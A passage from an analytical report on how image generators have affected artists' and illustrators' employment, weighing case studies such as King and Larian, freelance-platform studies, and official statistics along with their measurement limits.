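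Eurofound's *King, Internal restructuring in Sweden* (2025), a factsheet from the EU agency that tracks large layoffs, supports part of this account. It records a cut of around 10% of King's workforce, including 96 jobs in Sweden, and that the planned layoffs targeted the level designers who had developed the AI tool. About 80 people took voluntary buyouts. However, Eurofound compiles its database from news reports and company websites, so the factsheet may not be independent evidence of King's motive.

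King did not answer Mobilegamer.biz before publication. According to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft reportedly replacing laid off Candy Crush devs with AI*, Microsoft later described the cuts as "organizational and workforce changes" needed for success in a changing market and did not mention AI. In meetings, managers told staff they wanted fewer layers and less specialisation. That explanation fits the cuts to middle management better than the loss of level designers. In May, King had been open about needing AI. Fortune (2025) reported that month that designers would find it "extremely difficult" to update more than 18,000 levels without a first pass by AI.

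None of the King reports names artists among those replaced. A *Candy Crush* level is an arrangement of pieces on a board, and Eurofound describes one tool that plays new levels to check how hard they are. The case makes it more believable that a game company would replace people with AI, but it documents no lost art jobs.

The dispute at Larian was over the use of AI in art, not layoffs. In December 2025 Vincke told Bloomberg how the studio was using generative AI on its next game, *Divinity*, and the uses listed in the published interview included developing concept art. Players and former employees objected. According to Wccftech, one former developer wrote that they had loved working there "until AI" and that the studio's artists did not need AI to come up with ideas.

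Vincke replied that he had only described Larian using AI to explore ideas, and that artists developed the concept art. The studio had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. He told the games site IGN that Larian was not looking to trim teams and replace them with AI.

His figures are good evidence that there were no layoffs, since former staff could easily have contradicted them. But they don't show whether Larian would have hired more concept artists without the tools. A studio with a hit as large as *Baldur's Gate 3* can expand its art team even while saving hours on each design, but a smaller studio with the same tools and less money might stop hiring.

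### Studios that avoid generated art

In January 2026 Larian stopped using generative AI in concept art. Vincke said this would leave no room for doubt about where the art came from, according to VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing*. He added that Larian would use AI-generated assets in a finished game only if the model was trained on data the studio owned. The studio kept experimenting with AI in other departments.

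Gerblick (2026), in *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo*, reported that the game's developer apologised in June 2026 for AI in a playable demo, called it an oversight and promised that the full game would contain no generated assets. After Epic's artists showed how they used AI, Poncle, the studio behind *Vampire Survivors*, said it was reviewing a planned collaboration with *Fortnite*. In GDC's survey, about 16% of respondents worked for companies that allowed no generative AI tools, while about 6% worked for companies that required them. The head of one Norwegian studio told GDC that the studio had no use for tools that create assets, because the team got its joy from making the game.

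Most of these studios are protecting their reputation or their principles, and any effect on artists' jobs is a by-product, though it can still help artists. If players punish a studio for using generated art in a finished game, the studio has to pay someone to draw the final version. Work on rough sketches is less protected because players never see them, and Larian's use of AI became controversial only because Vincke talked about it.

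### Artists who kept their jobs

In *AI Killed My Job*, the journalist Brian Merchant publishes workers' stories of how AI has affected their work. Because workers choose whether to contribute, the stories can show how AI displaces someone but not how often this happens. They may also underrepresent people who still have a job but no longer draw in it.

Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian illustrator, finished a degree in graphic design in 2025 and joined a textbook publisher, where her work turned out to be typing instructions into an image generator. "I ended up becoming a prompt editor," she told Azmi (2026) in *Hired to draw, told to prompt*, a report in The Straits Times. At university, her lecturers had mostly mentioned generative AI to warn students against using it for assignments, and she had thought its pictures were bad. Her employer was not a game studio, but studios could change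 similar junior jobs in the same way.

A senior artist in Ukraine told GDC about similar pressure: "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." An artist and solo developer in Washington state felt unable to compete without some AI but refused to put its output in a game. All three still had work, so a survey of layoffs alone would have recorded no harm to them.

It is harder to say what happened to the people who might have worked beside them. If Ain's publisher once needed three illustrators for its textbooks and now needs one prompt editor, two jobs have gone, possibly without a layoff. Studios' layoff figures also leave out graduates who were never hired, whether or not AI is the reason. GDC surveyed about 50 students, and 74% were worried about their job prospects in games. They mentioned AI, a shortage of entry-level jobs and competition from experienced people who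 had been laid off.

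## Freelance platform studies and employment statistics

Surveys and layoff figures record what happened to artists after image generators appeared, but not what would have happened without the generators. Economists often estimate their effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected group over the same period.

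Suppose freelance artists' monthly earnings fell from $200 to $180 after image generators arrived, while data-entry freelancers' earnings fell from $200 to $190. Data-entry workers faced no competition from image generators, so the artists would probably have lost $10 anyway. The other $10 they lost is the estimated effect of image generators.

Comparing freelance illustration with data entry shows the effect of image generators only if demand for both would have changed by the same amount without AI. If clients short of money cut illustration before data entry, the estimate counts part of a slowdown as an effect of image generators. Researchers can check whether demand for the two moved together before image generators were released. If it did, the assumption is more believable, but it still isn't proven.

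### Upwork freelancers in 2022 and 2023

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for short, mostly remote jobs. They collected work histories from public profiles and compared freelancers in design, image editing and art with freelancers whose work had little to do with pictures. The data covered about 81,000 freelancers across both groups from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, the designers and artists started 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than the comparison group's trend implied.

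Since earnings fell by more than jobs, the average job probably paid about 3% less, either because fees fell or because the better-paid jobs disappeared. Freelancers in the sample started a job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% fall in earnings is about $10 a month. Many must have had other income, which the data don't include, so an illustrator who left Upwork for a better-paying publisher would look the same as one who lost the work to Midjourney.

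Hui and colleagues found similar trends in the two groups before April 2022 and a widening gap in the months afterwards. They also compared the designers' and artists' results with those from the same months a year earlier, which rules out seasonal patterns, and again found declines. These checks make a real effect likely, although four months is a short period for establishing that the two groups had similar trends.

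The true effect may have been larger than 5.2%. Midjourney opened to the public only in July 2022, so the "after" period includes months when few clients could have generated images. ChatGPT, released that November, may have taken work from the comparison group and so narrowed the gap. The researchers also saw only profiles that were still active in April 2023. If designers closed their accounts faster than other freelancers, the people with the largest losses would be missing.

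Among designers and artists on Upwork, those who had earned more before April 2022 suffered larger declines. Most other measures of freelancer quality showed the same pattern, though often without statistical significance, and Hui and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Their later summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, states without this caveat that highly skilled freelancers were disproportionately affected. AI tools may have helped weaker freelancers more, or the best freelancers may have kept their prices high after a cheap substitute arrived.

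### Why two studies of job postings disagree

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job postings on a freelance platform. Image generators reduced postings for image creation by 17%, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to more manual work.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also counted postings, using data from a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They grouped jobs that required similar skills into "submarkets". Postings fell by about 20% in submarkets exposed to language models, close to the 21% in the other study. But in an appendix on image-related submarkets, they found no statistically significant change in postings, bids or money paid.

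A finding of "no significant change" can still be consistent with a large effect. Liu and colleagues estimated that image-related postings barely changed between July and November 2022, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 8%. For money paid, their central estimate was a fall of about 14%, with a margin from a fall of a third to a rise of 13%. The 5.2% drop in earnings on Upwork is well within that range, but the 17% drop in postings is outside the range for postings.

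The dates probably explain some of the disagreement. In the July-to-November test, clients had only a few months to discover image generators and change their habits. Liu and colleagues ran another test that continued until August 2023, but it used ChatGPT's launch as the starting point, so the "before" period included several months in which Midjourney was already available. Any work lost in those months made the later decline look smaller. They still estimated that postings fell by about 5%, with a margin from an 11% fall to a 1% rise.

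A study of total postings and a study of average changes across submarkets can also report different declines for the same platform and both be right. Liu and colleagues appear to give every submarket equal weight. Suppose one submarket has 900 postings and nine small ones have 100 between them. If the large one loses 20% of its postings and the others lose none, total postings fall by 18%, but the average decline across submarkets is only 2%.

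Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers and did not count job posts or the number of freelancers competing for them. A freelancer can get fewer jobs even when clients post as many as before, because more people are competing for them. If 100 jobs go to 55 freelancers instead of 50, each gets 9% fewer on average.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Demirci and co-authors compared writing and coding with manual jobs, while Liu and colleagues compared image work with submarkets that had little exposure to language models. If demand for the comparison work was rising for reasons unrelated to AI, the studies would overstate the loss in image work.

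All three studies cover the first year or so of image generators, when their pictures often had visible faults. The studies are better evidence that clients had begun replacing freelancers than of how many they have replaced since.

### Upwork in 2025 and 2026

The newest platform figures are from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Art and illustration made up 1.10% of Upwork's job postings in the first half of 2026, down from 1.24% a year earlier, a relative fall of about 11%. The report does not include Upwork's total number of postings, which would have had to grow by about 13% for the number of art and illustration postings to hold steady.

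Graphic, editorial and presentation design fell by much less, from 10.61% to 10.47%, while video and animation rose from 8.60% to 9.98%. The result can therefore depend heavily on the comparison group. Postings for illustration fell by about 10% in a year relative to graphic design, but by about 24% relative to video and animation. Neither group is a good choice, since clients can also generate logos and video with AI.

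Chin and colleagues conclude that clients still hire freelancers for "visual production". This is fair for design and video, but not for illustration, a small category that moved in the opposite direction. Graphic design has almost ten times as many postings as illustration, so if Upwork had a similar mix in 2022, the 5.2% loss that Hui and colleagues measured mostly reflects what happened to graphic designers.

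People seem to be making pictures with ChatGPT instead of, or as well as, paying for them. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9% of a sample of personal and work conversations, more than five times its share of Upwork postings. But some of this use, such as turning a photograph of a dog into a cartoon, probably would not have led to a commission anyway. The report does not estimate how many of these pictures replaced paid work. Both companies have an interest in the answer, because OpenAI sells access to an image generator and Upwork needs freelancers and clients to believe that its marketplace has a future.

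Posting counts also don't show what clients pay. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs in the same category and month. The AI-related jobs include developing software, making videos and improving AI output, so the average doesn't show whether an illustrator gets more or less for correcting a generated picture than for drawing one from scratch.

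Freelancers use generative AI themselves, which can push prices down even if no clients leave. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi platform freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now took AI at most 15 minutes. If all his competitors can work that fast, clients may post just as many logo jobs but pay much less for each.

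### Makridis and exposure to language models

Platforms cover only a small part of the market for art, so economists have also looked at national statistics. Makridis summarises a 2026 study of American artists' pay and employment up to 2024 in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. He compared artistic occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed, and found no clear difference in how their wages changed. Employment grew more slowly in some of the more exposed occupations in 2023, but the gap was modest.

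He measured exposure with an index of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or help with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors 0.50, craft artists under 0.30 and dancers 0.04. The index is a poor measure for people who draw. It covers tasks a language model can help an illustrator with, such as understanding a brief, answering emails and writing invoices, but it was not designed to capture the effect of Midjourney, which competes with the drawing itself.

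An occupation with a low score could therefore still lose a lot of work to image generators. It would then be counted in the less exposed group, and its losses would make the more exposed group look better off by comparison. Makridis's results are reasonable evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but they are weak evidence about illustrators because his comparison groups them with composers, disc jockeys and dancers.

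Makridis's figures from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, are less reassuring than his conclusion. Artists in occupations exposed to AI earned slightly more in 2023, but the gain partly faded in 2024, while their working hours stayed high. Makridis interprets this as artists reorganising their work around AI. It could also mean that they were working longer for little extra money, as the comics artist Zhu Gengfu said he did after losing his job in Hangzhou.

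### The 200,000 lost creative jobs

Wilkins reported in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (September 2026) that the United States had lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in four years. The figure comes from Politano, who was much more careful about the cause. He wrote that the exact share of the losses due to AI was extremely difficult to prove, and named consolidation in Hollywood, production moving abroad and competition from social media creators as other reasons.

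Few of the lost jobs can have belonged to illustrators. Nearly half were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing, which leaves about 30,000 for everything else, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. The jobs are also counted by industry rather than occupation, so the losses include an accountant dismissed by a film studio but not an illustrator dismissed by a toy company.

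A raw fall in employment, like the recruiter Leo Li's 70% figure for illustrator jobs in China, combines the effects of AI with those of every other cause in the period. Newspapers and magazines had been cutting staff for decades before ChatGPT. Streaming companies had spent more on new programmes than they earned from subscribers, and then made fewer programmes.

Politano's best argument for AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment was growing. This is an informal difference-in-differences comparison with a weak comparison group. Concerts and museums did not share Hollywood's streaming losses or publishing's long decline, so there is little reason to think that employment in the two groups would have moved together without AI. The argument is stronger for graphic design, where employment had been fairly steady until the recent downturn.

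By contrast, Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, concludes in *Creative Disruption* (2026) that AI was not responsible for California's loss of about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. It attributes half of the loss to national industry trends and half to conditions in California, such as high costs.

That calculation can't rule AI out. If image generators reduced demand for artists everywhere in the United States, the loss would appear as an industry trend. The college's comparison of occupations is better evidence, because the quarter of creative jobs most exposed to AI grew while the rest of the creative economy shrank. Artists were among those adding jobs, but so were software developers, and the report doesn't separate illustrators from other artists.

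Otis College also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, none of whom described AI replacing an entire role. An art director at one game studio said the studio used no AI because players disliked it and it wasn't efficient enough at drawing 2D art. These accounts, like that of the Chinese studio head who said Midjourney had replaced nobody, come from people still in work.

### Adobe's count of job postings

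Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reported that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals and would benefit from evidence that the tools don't eliminate their jobs. The more serious problem is that the two counts come from different sources.

The September postings came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe took the April postings from Revelio Labs, an employment data company. Different collectors find different numbers of postings even on the same day, so an 8% rise could appear while hiring was falling. Hiring may also differ between spring and autumn, and employers don't fill every job they advertise.

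Adobe's breakdown of the postings that required AI skills includes graphic designers, video editors and animators, but not illustrators or concept artists. Some creatives told Adobe they were making fewer pictures and videos for social media because clients now generated their own. Most freelance commissions never appear on a job board, so a count of postings would miss this loss even if Adobe had used the same source twice.

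### Where illustrators disappear from official figures

Payroll data, which government statisticians collect from employers, leave out the self-employed. An illustrator who freelances for several publishers could lose all her income without changing the count. The 200,000 figure covers the kind of jobs that employers report, so it leaves out the self-employed too.

Household surveys include freelancers, which is why Makridis prefers them for artists. But they usually classify people by their main job. If an illustrator loses half her commissions but still spends most of her working week drawing, the surveys still count her as an employed artist. If she takes a café job and draws at weekends, they count her as a café worker, and total employment doesn't change.

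Occupation codes can also hide job losses among illustrators and concept artists. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts illustrators in the same category as painters and sculptors, and it has no separate category for concept artists. For example, if a category had 300 illustrators and 700 other artists, and 60 illustrators left the trade, the number of illustrators would fall by 20% but the category would shrink by only 6%. If 60 other people became painters, the category wouldn't shrink at all.

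Lower fees are the hardest loss to detect by counting jobs. For example, if an illustrator still draws 20 book covers a year but her fee falls from £500 to £350 each, she loses £3,000 a year while keeping the same occupation, the same number of commissions and perhaps the same clients. Income figures could reveal the loss, but only if they separated illustrators from other artists and income from drawing from other earnings.
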